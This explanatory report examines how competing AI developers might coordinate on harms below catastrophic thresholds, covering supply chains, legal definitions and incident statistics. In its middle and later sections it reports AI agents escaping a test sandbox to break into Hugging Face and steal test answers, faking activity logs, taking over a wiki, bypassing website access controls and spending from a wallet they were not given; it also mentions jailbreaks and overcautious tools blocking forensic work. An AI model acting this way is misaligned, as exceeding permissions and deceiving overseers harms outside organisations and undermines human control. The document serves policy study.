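# Industry Coordination on AI Hazards Short of Catastrophe as More Developers Gain Advanced Capabilities

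## Developers, hazards and the idea of industry coordination

Industry coordination on AI hazards means competing AI developers sharing safety information or following common safety rules. The hazards covered here are conditions that may lead to serious harm below the thresholds that laws and company policies set for catastrophic risk. Such harm includes fraud, sexualised images of real people and break-ins by AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision). Suppose a fraudster finds a prompt that gets a chatbot to write convincing messages in the name of a bank. The developer notices, retrains the model to refuse and closes the fraudster's account. The fraudster then resumes the same day by using the prompt on a rival's chatbot, whose developer has never seen it.

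That case is hypothetical, but Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, met the same mechanism as a defender in 2026. It was investigating an intrusion into its own systems, and the closed AI tools it tried blocked the forensic work because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. According to Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, Hugging Face then ran GLM 5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own machines, used it to analyse more than 17,000 actions and contained the intrusion. Nvidia promotes open models and cites the incident to argue for them. The incident is also evidence that one company's refusal has little effect once another capable model is available. Here that helped the defenders, who would have been stuck if every developer had applied the same filter.

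### Who builds and supplies AI

The AI industry includes thousands of organisations, few of which train large models. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) started from 36 major model providers, followed their relationships through more than 13,000 public documents and found about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 after dropping those that rarely appeared. This matters for safety because the firms that can see a misuse are often not the ones that can stop it.

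Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability. They mostly keep a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, on servers they control and sell access to the model. Every request passes through those servers, so the company can log it, filter it, change the model or cut off a customer's access. A cleverly written prompt can still get past the protections, but the company can react quickly.

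Makers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, run and alter. Before release, a developer can choose the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, test it for misuse and write a licence. After release, the developer has little control over the model. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024) explains that other people can fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on new data, until the original protections no longer work, and that many open models run on fairly cheap hardware where nobody monitors their use. Some companies release both open and closed models. Google, for example, sells access to its Gemini models and gives away the weights of Gemma.

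Many firms work with models they did not train. Adapters fine-tune an existing model for a particular purpose, as the makers of Meditron did when they turned Meta's Llama into a medical model. Fine-tuning can strengthen the original protections or weaken them, sometimes unintentionally. Hosts such as Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai make models available to others and can remove those that break their rules. Some hosts also run models for their visitors, so they can see how people use a model much as a closed developer can. Deployers build a model into a product, such as a bank's help line or an image app, and decide who may use it and for what. They are often smaller and less technically capable than developers, according to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), yet they customise the model for the settings where harm happens.

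Intimate images made without the subject's consent show how the means of preventing a hazard are divided among several parties. According to Srikumar and colleagues, the developer can screen training data for harmful material, and both developers and adapters can build in content filters. A host can enforce its rules against models tailored to produce such images, a deployer can add detection and a way for users to complain, and the social network where the images end up can limit their spread. With a closed image generator, one company may hold most of these means, which makes responsibility clearer but concentrates control and leaves outsiders less able to see what goes on. With an open-weight generator, different parties hold them, and the person depicted has to work out which one to contact.

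Each firm can usually see only the components it manages, according to *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026); the deployer sends inputs and receives outputs without insight into the model, while the developer may know nothing about the product built around it. The European Union's AI Act addresses this by giving separate duties to providers of general-purpose models, providers of the systems built on them, and deployers. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that a firm that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk under the Act takes on the provider's duties, and the original provider must cooperate with it. Coordination among competing developers instead links firms at the same level of the supply chain, so it can reach most of the means of prevention for closed models but only a few for open-weight models.

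### Safeguards

A safeguard is any measure that keeps a model from causing or assisting harm. Developers train models to refuse certain requests and add other safeguards outside the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's list, which includes blocklists, custom classifiers (programs that sort text or images into acceptable and unacceptable), filters against prompt injection (instructions hidden by an attacker in material the model reads) and human review. Companies also watch for suspicious patterns of use and ban accounts.

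All of these safeguards can fail. The fraudster's wording, for instance, was a jailbreak, an input that gets round a model's safeguards. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the filters, monitoring and account bans stay on the developer's servers. Only the trained refusals travel with the model, and fine-tuning can remove those. A licence that forbids misuse travels too, but Srikumar and colleagues doubt that licences have much practical effect, because they are hard to enforce.

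Stricter safeguards also have drawbacks, as Hugging Face found. Someone has to decide which topics a model will refuse, and a filter that stops more attackers will usually also stop more nurses, novelists and security staff. Two developers with equally good engineers can still make different choices. A common safeguard therefore requires developers to agree on what models should refuse, which is harder than agreeing on code.

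### Sharing, reporting and responding

People use "coordination" for activities that need quite different mechanisms. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, distinguishes them most usefully in its May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. Information sharing is the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. Incident reporting is formally notifying a designated authority that a qualifying event has occurred. Incident response is containing an incident and recovering from it.

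| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuing | After the event, within a set period | In real time, from the moment of discovery |
| Direction | Among many parties | One way, usually from company to authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
| Actors | Industry, researchers, government | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

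In the bank fraud, the developer responds by banning the account and repairing its filter. If it also sends the offending wording to its rivals, it is sharing information, and only this step addresses the fraudster's move to another chatbot. If customers have lost money and the law counts the loss as a qualifying event, the developer must also report it to the authority. Rivals may still not know about the fraud unless someone has arranged for the authority to tell them.

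The brief warns against combining these activities. Sharing depends on trust, and a company that fears a penalty, a lawsuit or a lost sale will share less. If taking part in a voluntary exchange could trigger a duty to report, companies will withhold what they know. Reporting duties also do not create the staff and procedures needed for a response. The reasoning is sound, though it comes from a body whose members would have to do the reporting and so have an interest in keeping the duty narrow. The brief would leave most near misses and lower-severity incidents to voluntary channels. Many events short of catastrophe fall into these categories, so an authority would learn of them only if companies chose to disclose them.

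The Frontier Model Forum limits itself to sharing information. Its slides of the same title (2026), prepared for a workshop of the US standards agency NIST, state that it has no part in mandatory incident reporting. Its members' agreement of March 2025 covers only information tied to the most serious risks of frontier AI, so ordinary fraud like that in the example would probably fall outside it.

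### From a theory to rival bodies

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, predates most of the developers' products. It describes safety as a collective action problem, in which everyone would do better if all cooperated, but each has a reason not to. Careful testing takes time and money, so if releasing a product first brings an advantage, a company can get ahead by testing less. Its rivals then cut their own testing to catch up. The companies end up in much the same order as if none had cut testing, but with riskier products.

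The argument depends on developers gaining a real advantage from being first. Askell and colleagues concede that they may not, since latecomers can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. If so, developers are under less pressure to cut corners. They also ask why drug companies, which race to market too, do not cut corners on safety to the same extent. They answer that regulation, liability and customers make an unsafe drug expensive for the firm that sells it. They expected those forces to be weaker in AI, because buyers cannot easily judge how safe a model is and because much of the harm falls on people who never bought it. Fraud is a good example of such harm, because the victim is seldom the developer's customer, though the fraudster may be.

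According to the paper, five conditions make cooperation more likely: trust between developers, large shared gains if all cooperate, small losses for a company that cooperates when others don't, small gains for one that cheats, and large shared losses if all cheat. By these criteria, warning rivals about a new jailbreak should be among the easier things to agree on, because the sender reveals a weakness in its own product but loses little else if rivals never send warnings back. Delaying a finished model's release until it passes a common test should be much harder. The paper stresses that neither requires companies to stop competing on the quality of their models.

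In July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments at the White House, including to test their models before release and to share information about risks with each other and with governments. Days later, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum. Amazon and Meta joined afterwards, and these six were still the only members when Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, testified at a hearing in June 2026. By then the Forum had announced in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that its members were exchanging jailbreaks and security weaknesses and that it meant to try the same with other frontier companies.

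In the summer of 2026 the field split, largely over open models. In July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others signed an open letter defending open-weight AI, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). Within days, Nvidia was leading a new Open Secure AI Alliance to build and share open tools for cyber defence, prompted by an OpenAI agent's intrusion at Hugging Face. The same three companies were absent (Uko, 2026, *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance*). Nvidia now lists more than 120 partners, including Amazon and Microsoft, which also belong to the Forum.

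The three absentees, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, hope to launch their own project, a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027 (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). The head of Cohere, a Canadian developer and a partner in Nvidia's alliance, has accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who writes them.

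Developers still make general pledges together despite their divisions. Nvidia, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all signed the ten Dumfries House Principles (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, 4 December 2026). Signing principles requires little of them, however, and the US government has begun to ask for more. The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count three serious bills on frontier AI before Congress, each of which would create a new regulator.

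Developers thus have several places in which to coordinate but no agreement on which should set the rules. Whether any of them can reduce fraud, image abuse or break-ins depends on three questions that their structure does not answer. The first is how harms of this size become visible when each firm sees only its own part of the chain and most victims are outsiders. The second is why coordination gets harder as more developers gain the same capabilities, and whether it gets harder for every kind of harm. The third is which shared mechanisms make a difference once a fraudster can try another model.

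## What counts as a hazard short of catastrophe

Hazards short of catastrophe fall between a lower and an upper threshold. Laws and company frameworks use figures to set the upper threshold, where a risk counts as catastrophic. The lower threshold, where an event becomes serious, is harder to place because official definitions describe it only in words.

### The upper edge

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, "arising from a single incident". The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with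 a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft or extortion without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its original threshold was 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, but an amendment signed in March 2026 replaced this with California's definition, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeats the words "single incident".

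Some hazards can never reach this threshold, however large they grow, because the definition counts only deaths, serious injuries and property. Someone could make sexualised images of every pupil in a state's schools without approaching either figure, unless a court treated the psychological harm as serious injury. The definition also excludes most crimes that people direct. If a gang used a chatbot to steal $2 billion in a single incident, the clause on crimes probably wouldn't cover the theft, because the gang was supervising the chatbot.

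Both states, though, set a much lower threshold for certain mechanisms. Developers must report "critical safety incidents", which include any loss of control of a frontier model that causes bodily injury, even to one person. These incidents also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, even if no one is injured, provided the manner of the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

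Companies have mostly chosen far higher figures. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) defined "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) used similar numbers to illustrate catastrophe. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025) was closer to the state figures, at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. An accident that killed 500 people would be catastrophic under California's definition but below the threshold in OpenAI's framework. The state figures are the better upper limit for hazards short of catastrophe, because any harm below them is also below the companies' figures.

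Companies also use their figures differently, to work out which capabilities could lead to harm on that scale. They test for those capabilities and act when a model has them, whether or not it has harmed anyone. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that its upcoming model Astra had reached the critical threshold for autonomous cyberattacks and paused some internal work, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

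### The lower edge

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defined AI incidents and hazards in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024). An AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An incident is serious if someone dies or the harm is serious, though disruption of infrastructure must also be irreversible. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident, so the term includes near misses.

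The EU AI Act defines "serious incident" in much the same way. The one large difference is that it counts even minor infringements of EU duties that protect fundamental rights. The bar for infrastructure is higher, so an attack that shut down a hospital's computers for three days might not qualify if staff restored them and no patient was harmed. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, criticize the definition for leaving out many harms that most people would consider serious.

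Few companies have to report such incidents yet. The Act requires reports from firms that provide or deploy high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. But an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Providers of the most capable general-purpose models still have a separate reporting duty. That duty does not cover deployers, so a bank whose chatbot misleads customers does not have to report it under the Act for now.

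The OECD's definition of a serious incident is the more useful lower bound because it covers every kind of company and allows for a series of events. The table applies each definition to invented cases, assuming that each case involves a frontier model and a provider covered by the EU duty.

| Event | California and New York: reportable? | EU AI Act: serious incident? | OECD term |
|---|---|---|---|
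| An agent tries to break into a company and fails | No | No | Hazard |
| One person loses $150,000 in a fraud written by a chatbot | No | Arguable, as serious harm to property | Incident, arguably serious |
| 10,000 people each lose $150,000 in separate frauds | No | Arguable, fraud by fraud | Serious incident, if the frauds form a series |
| Someone makes a sexualised image of a real person | No | Probably, as a breach of duties protecting rights | Incident, often serious |
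| A chatbot contributes to a suicide | Only if the developer had lost control of the model | Yes | Serious incident |
| An agent breaks into a company's servers and does little damage | Only if it deceived its developer in a way that shows greater catastrophic risk | Arguable | Incident |
| An unsupervised agent steals $1.2 billion in one attack | Yes | Yes | Serious incident |

### One event, many events or none

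Some AI hazards short of catastrophe are smaller versions of one, though discussions of AI harm often treat all of them that way. For example, if an agent deletes a hospital's appointment records, staff can establish when it happened, how much damage it did and what caused it, and one good investigation may be enough to prevent a repeat.

Fraud is different because the harm lies in the number of cases, so someone has to count them. A single victim's loss would not interest a national regulator, and a thorough investigation of one case reveals little about the others.

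Harm that builds up slowly may involve no single event to count. If chatbots gradually weakened teenagers' friendships, for example, only a comparison of similar groups over time would reveal it.

A precursor is an event that does little damage but shows that the conditions for something much worse already exist. It matters mainly as a warning, so the damage it does is a poor guide to its importance. An event can be both a precursor and one of many small harms, as when a fraudster tests a new method on a few people before using it on thousands.

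Total harm can exceed a threshold for single incidents even when no incident comes close to it. Suppose that in one year criminals use AI models to commit 10,000 frauds of $150,000 each. The losses total $1.5 billion, which is more than the $1 billion figure in the state laws, but each fraud is only 0.015% of that figure. If the frauds are spread evenly over five developers' models, a developer that traced every fraud on its own service would find only 2,000 frauds and $300 million in losses. Someone would have to combine all five developers' records to find the full total.

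Neither statute defines "single incident". If one automated operation committed all the frauds in a week, a regulator could argue that they were one incident. The operation would need to commit 6,667 frauds to pass $1 billion, and it would have to run without meaningful human oversight.

Lawmakers have reasons to look at single incidents rather than totals. A sudden loss of $1.5 billion can bring down a bank, whereas the same loss from a year of frauds is spread across many banks and police forces that deal with fraud every day. It is also hard to tell how much of a total AI caused. If half the frauds would have happened without AI, then AI added $750 million in losses, and a developer would struggle to work out that proportion. These are good reasons not to apply the emergency rules to frauds, but they don't make the harm small. An insurer can absorb a loss that would ruin a family, so $1.5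 billion taken from 10,000 households may well do more damage than the same sum taken from one large company. The frauds belong in the middle category as a group, with an estimate of AI's share where possible.

### How severity scales rate incidents

A graded scale avoids the sharp cutoff of a legal threshold. The MIT AI Incident Tracker rates each incident on ten kinds of harm, including physical injury, financial loss, loss of privacy and malicious content. Each kind gets separate ratings for direct harm, indirect harm and harm that the incident description only implies. Image abuse can therefore get a high rating, even though the state laws have no unit for measuring it.

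*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed the 1,498 incidents in the tracker as of June 2026. The tracker rates every incident from 0 to 5 on every kind of harm. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents (78%) had a rating of 1 and only 10 had a rating of 5. Many of the 1,166 probably had little to do with money, so these ratings don't show that AI rarely causes large losses.

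The ratings rank incidents by severity, but an incident rated 4 is not necessarily twice as bad as one rated 2. Adding or averaging the ratings therefore has no clear meaning, and nobody can use them to work out how many small frauds equal one large theft. Entries in the AI Incident Database, which supplies the tracker's reports, also differ in size. Some describe a single case of harm and others describe hundreds, as Mengesha and colleagues point out.

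Summary measures of such ratings need care, because two that Giudici and colleagues calculate rank the kinds of direct harm in opposite orders. The first measures how far the ratings lean towards the severe end, and it puts malicious content first and environmental harm last. The second measures how unevenly incidents are distributed over the rating levels, and it reverses the order because almost all incidents have the same low environmental rating. Environmental harm scores 0.461 on this measure, and a kind of harm for which every incident had the same rating would score about 0.462. Giudici and colleagues suggest that high scores on the second measure may help decide which harms to examine more closely, but they warn that these scores do not indicate greater severity. The first measure is the better guide for choosing among hazards short of catastrophe.

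### Size, mechanism and potential

The breach of Hugging Face is the best-documented case near the upper end of this range. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July 2026, and five days later OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), OpenAI had been testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off the filters that normally block such work and confined the models to a computing environment with no internet access. The models used a previously unknown software flaw to get online, then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. About 700 AI agents took part, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. KQED, a public broadcaster, reported that Hugging Face had stopped the attack days before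 OpenAI linked it to the testing.

The breach was minor in size, with limited financial loss and no injuries, so only the clause on deception could have made it reportable in California. In July, Arnold and Llerena doubted that it met every part of that clause, partly because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. On 10 August a state official told a hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold". Later that month the research group METR reported on the agents' behaviour, and according to Mission Local, the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. That strengthens the case for deception, but it is still debatable whether the breach showed materially increased catastrophic risk. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that similar breaches disclosed by Anthropic and Meta did not trigger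 the law either.

The agency that receives the reports defends the result, arguing that SB 53 was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. It has a point, since a stolen employee password would reveal nothing new about AI. Arnold and Llerena object that officials often cannot tell whether an incident shows deception or greater risk until they have the information a report would provide. They would instead base reporting on how much an event adds to what the government and public know about the risks.

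This breach should be classed by its potential harm, which makes it a precursor. Three state lawmakers called it a "warning shot" (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026), and Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect incidents of unauthorised access by models to become more frequent and consequential. Because people can imagine a worse version of almost any event, a reasonable limit is to count potential harm only when the event itself included the dangerous step. Here the agents did escape confinement and attack an outsider, and a much worse outcome might have required little more than a different target. However, OpenAI had removed filters that its public products keep, so the breach is stronger evidence about model testing than about ordinary use.

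The breach fell below the threshold but still prompted a lawsuit. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that a lack of safeguards led to the hack, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026).

In June 2026 another OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it only in September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable". Both judgements can be right, because an agent's entry into a government health system without permission is serious regardless of what the agent took. Whether the incident counts as a hazard should therefore depend on what the agent did rather than on the damage.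 Investigators can usually establish the entry long before they know the full damage, so if the duty to warn depended on the damage, the owner of the system might hear too late to limit it. A rule based on what the agent did could also catch trivial cases, such as an agent opening a page that someone forgot to protect, but restricting the rule to sensitive data and essential services would exclude most of those.

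Loneliness among young users of AI companions is a harder case, because nobody has shown that the AI causes it. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that 33% had used AI as a companion, according to 404 Media's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. The chatbots may have made them lonelier, but lonely people may be more likely to turn to a chatbot, and a third factor such as illness or a recent move could explain both. About 93% of those surveyed had at least one strong in-person friendship, which suggests that AI hasn't widely replaced friends but doesn't rule out an effect on a minority.

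Even a slight effect on a third of young people would add up to a great deal of harm, but the survey does not establish any effect. For now, AI companionship is therefore a possible hazard of the slow, cumulative kind, and the loneliness in the survey does not count as an incident. Studies that follow the same people over time, or that limit chatbot use for a randomly chosen group, could change this classification. Developers could reasonably share what they know about heavy use before then, because harm would continue while they waited for proof if the effect is real.

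### Is the category arbitrary?

The upper limit of this category depends partly on how laws happen to be drafted. New York lowered its threshold for catastrophe from 100 victims to more than 50 within a few months, although the hazards had not changed. An accident that seriously injures 50 people is in the category, but one that injures 51 is not. The category also groups fraud, image abuse and loneliness, whose remedies have little in common, and separates the Hugging Face breach from catastrophic cyberattacks that would use the same skills. A developer that assigned catastrophic and lesser hazards to different teams could miss that connection.

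Most frauds and abusive images, however, fall far below any numerical limit for catastrophe, so the odd results that such limits give for borderline cases rarely affect them. They also happen often, so a developer can change a safeguard against fraud, count the cases again and see whether the change worked. Nobody can learn to prevent an engineered pandemic this way. The case for a middle category is therefore strong for frequent harms but weak for precursors to catastrophe, which developers should handle according to what they could lead to.

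The category is defined by a gap in the present rules, so it will change when they do. California must review parts of SB 53 every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the review covers only which models and developers the law applies to, not the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. New York's new oversight office will have broad power to make rules, including on additional reporting, according to Cooley, so the gap may narrow there first.

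## How these harms come to be seen, and what the counts miss

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of AI harms and near misses, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026). AI may have done more harm, or people may have noticed and reported a larger share of it. The count alone is not enough to determine which, because most harms never reach a database and the share that does can change from year to year.

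### Six filters between a harm and a record

The visibility of a harm is the chance that it ends up in a public count. For that to happen, someone has to detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and disclose the record. A database then has to capture the disclosure, and its editors have to judge the case in scope. Each step works as a filter with a pass rate, which is the share of harms that get through out of those that reached it. Visibility is the product of the six rates:

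visibility = detection × attribution × recording × disclosure × capture × scope

Sudden harms are easier to detect than gradual ones. A stolen payment shows up on a bank statement, but a teenager's growing dependence on a chatbot may never strike anyone as an event. Developers also miss problems in their own systems. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 OpenAI published four cases of agents misbehaving in June, three of which it learned of only in August or September.

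People more readily attribute harm to AI when its involvement is obvious, as in a self-driving car crash. A fraudulent email looks much the same whether a person or a model wrote it, so a victim can report the loss accurately without learning that a model was involved. People also sometimes blame AI for photographs that were doctored without it, and these false records can inflate a count.

Whether a harm is recorded depends on whether anyone keeps a log or fills in a form that mentions AI. Frontier developers usually have logs, but someone running an open-weight model at home may keep none. If a police form has no space for AI involvement, that information is lost even when the victim supplies it.

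Whoever holds the record then decides whether to disclose it. A company may withhold it for fear of a lawsuit. A victim of image abuse has a good reason to stay silent, so a higher disclosure rate isn't always desirable.

Whether an incident gets recorded depends heavily on the press. Stanford HAI notes that the AI Incident Database leans towards English-language media and prominent cases. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) expect individual incidents to attract less coverage as AI becomes routine.

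Finally, database editors decide whether an event fits their definitions. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) compared three public databases and found that they define harm, risk and incident differently, so an event can count in one but not another.

In 2026, OpenAI's agents took over DSEwiki, a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, and used it as a message board. OpenAI's leadership knew for weeks without disclosing it, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The case had therefore passed the filters of detection and attribution inside the company and stopped at disclosure. It became public because outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective independently discovered roughly 17,000 posts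 and rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) recounts. OpenAI acknowledged the incident the day after the researchers published their findings.

OpenAI has signed an EU code of practice that sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web points out that a wiki full of agents' messages fits neither category cleanly.

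### What a rise in the count can mean

Suppose that 10,000 harms occur each year and that each of the six filters passes half of what reaches it. Visibility is then 0.5⁶, or 1.6%, and the database records 156 harms. If each filter passes 54% the next year, visibility rises to 2.5% and the database records 248 harms, an increase of 59% even though the number of harms hasn't changed. The AI Incident Database's actual increase of 55% could be reproduced if every filter's rate rose from 50% to just 53.8%. It could also be reproduced if a single filter's rate rose from 50% to 78%, which might happen if newspapers suddenly took a strong interest in chatbots.

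By the same arithmetic, a small drop in pass rates can hide much of an increase in harm. If each pass rate fell from 50% to 46%, visibility would fall by 39%, and a 55% rise in records would mean that harm had grown to more than two and a half times its earlier level. Trout and colleagues think that growing under-reporting in the AI Incident Database probably outweighs the effect of greater public attention, which would mean that the count understates the growth in harm.

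Nobody knows what share of incidents gets recorded, and the share surely differs between kinds of harm. If a database captures one in two self-driving crashes but only one in a thousand frauds, ten records of each represent 20 crashes and 10,000 frauds. A ranking by number of records would place the two hazards equally high.

Differences in how many harms each record covers can also distort a trend. Mengesha and colleagues looked for conversations in which US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged them or failed to discourage them. In the AI Incident Database they found two fully matching records for 2024, each about one suicide, and 12 for 2025. Of those 12, six described individual cases, three described safety tests and three were composite accounts, one of which drew on an OpenAI statement about numbers of users. By their estimate, the 12 records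 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Neither the sixfold rise in records nor the rise of at least five thousandfold in estimated harms is a believable trend, and the second rise occurred mostly because a few documents happened to describe large groups.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor counted 435 incidents in January 2026 alone, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. Its six-month average was 326 a month. The gap comes mostly from the last two filters, since the monitor collects news automatically in many languages while the AI Incident Database relies on human editors. Because both counts have risen sharply, a change in one database's editing is unlikely to explain the increase. But both draw on the news, so a surge of press interest in AI would raise them together.

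Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey surveyed organisations about their own AI incidents, so the results don't depend on press coverage. The share reporting any incidents was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, but among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. This is modest evidence of a real increase, concentrated in organisations that already had problems, though the figures depend on organisations noticing and admitting their incidents.

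### What each channel shows

Harm becomes public through several channels, including databases. Each channel misses different harms, and the number of recorded cases can rise even when nothing has got worse.

| Channel | Shows best | Tends to miss | What can raise the count without more harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press-based databases | Sudden, newsworthy events at many companies | Private, slow or routine harm | More press interest in AI |
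| Developers' own disclosures | Misuse and agent behaviour visible only in company logs | What the company did not look for or kept back | Better monitoring |
| Child-protection hotlines | Abuse images that online services find | Images made or shared where nobody scans | More scanning, or copies of one image |
| Lawsuits | Detailed claims of harm to a named party | Victims without money, proof or a legal claim | More lawyers taking AI cases |
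| Company filings | Risks that could cost investors money | Harm to outsiders that costs the company nothing | New habits in writing about risk |

OpenAI's disclosures contain information that a news database could hardly have found. By 16 October 2026 the company had published 19 cases of agents acting in ways it had not authorised, most of them from May or June. In one, a model bypassed the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. OpenAI could read that model's written reasoning, which showed it questioning whether it had permission and then deciding that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

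Nineteen is a count of write-ups, though, and one write-up can cover many events. OpenAI found 27 occasions on which a model in training had left itself notes to disregard its normal constraints, according to Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026). By 26 September OpenAI had also notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). The figures of 19 and 100 are compatible, because one case can affect several organisations and a notice does not prove damage, but 19 is a very poor measure of the size of the problem. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and evaluation traffic, so it may well publish more cases even if its agents behave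 better.

Developers also publish threat reports describing misuse campaigns they have shut down. These can explain an attacker's method in detail, but the company chooses the cases, and the reader does not learn how many similar campaigns went unnoticed. Totals of banned accounts cover more cases but do not separate harm from prevention, because a company may ban an account before its user has hurt anyone.

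The figures child-protection hotlines receive depend on how hard companies look for abuse material. US law requires online services to report child abuse material they become aware of, but does not require them to search for it. Anthropic reported no content in 2023 to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which runs the US hotline, and began reporting later. A zero like this could mean there was no abuse or that the company had not yet found any. The company figures that Trout and colleagues use also count pieces of content, not children.

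Lawsuits give more detail about each case, since a claimant has to set out what happened and who was responsible. Trout and colleagues used a George Washington University database of AI litigation to count suits over generative or frontier AI filed from 2023 to 2025, and found 173 after removing four duplicates. Yearly filings roughly tripled over that period. The total is a poor measure of fraud or abuse because it includes copyright claims, such as one by the Toronto Star against OpenAI. It also misses fraud victims who have nobody in the AI industry to sue because they cannot tell which model wrote the message.

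### Do companies tell investors?

Companies whose shares trade in the United States must describe in their filings the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they can be held liable for misleading statements. If harm to the public eventually costs companies money, it should appear in these filings. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Whose Risks Count?* by comparing AI incidents with what the companies involved had told investors.

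The researchers gathered 9,001 incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026, and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. Language models sorted both the incidents and the disclosed risks into 24 types, and their labels agreed closely with a human coder's on a sample of 100 incidents. For the 1,901 incidents with filings both before and after the event, the researchers checked whether the company had mentioned that type of risk beforehand and whether it did so in its next filing.

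Of the 1,901 incidents, 950 (half) involved a type of risk that the company mentioned neither before nor after the incident, and 845 involved a type it mentioned both times. In only 99 cases (5%) did the company add the type of risk afterwards, and in seven it dropped a type it had previously listed. Companies themselves reported just 33 of the incidents (1.7%).

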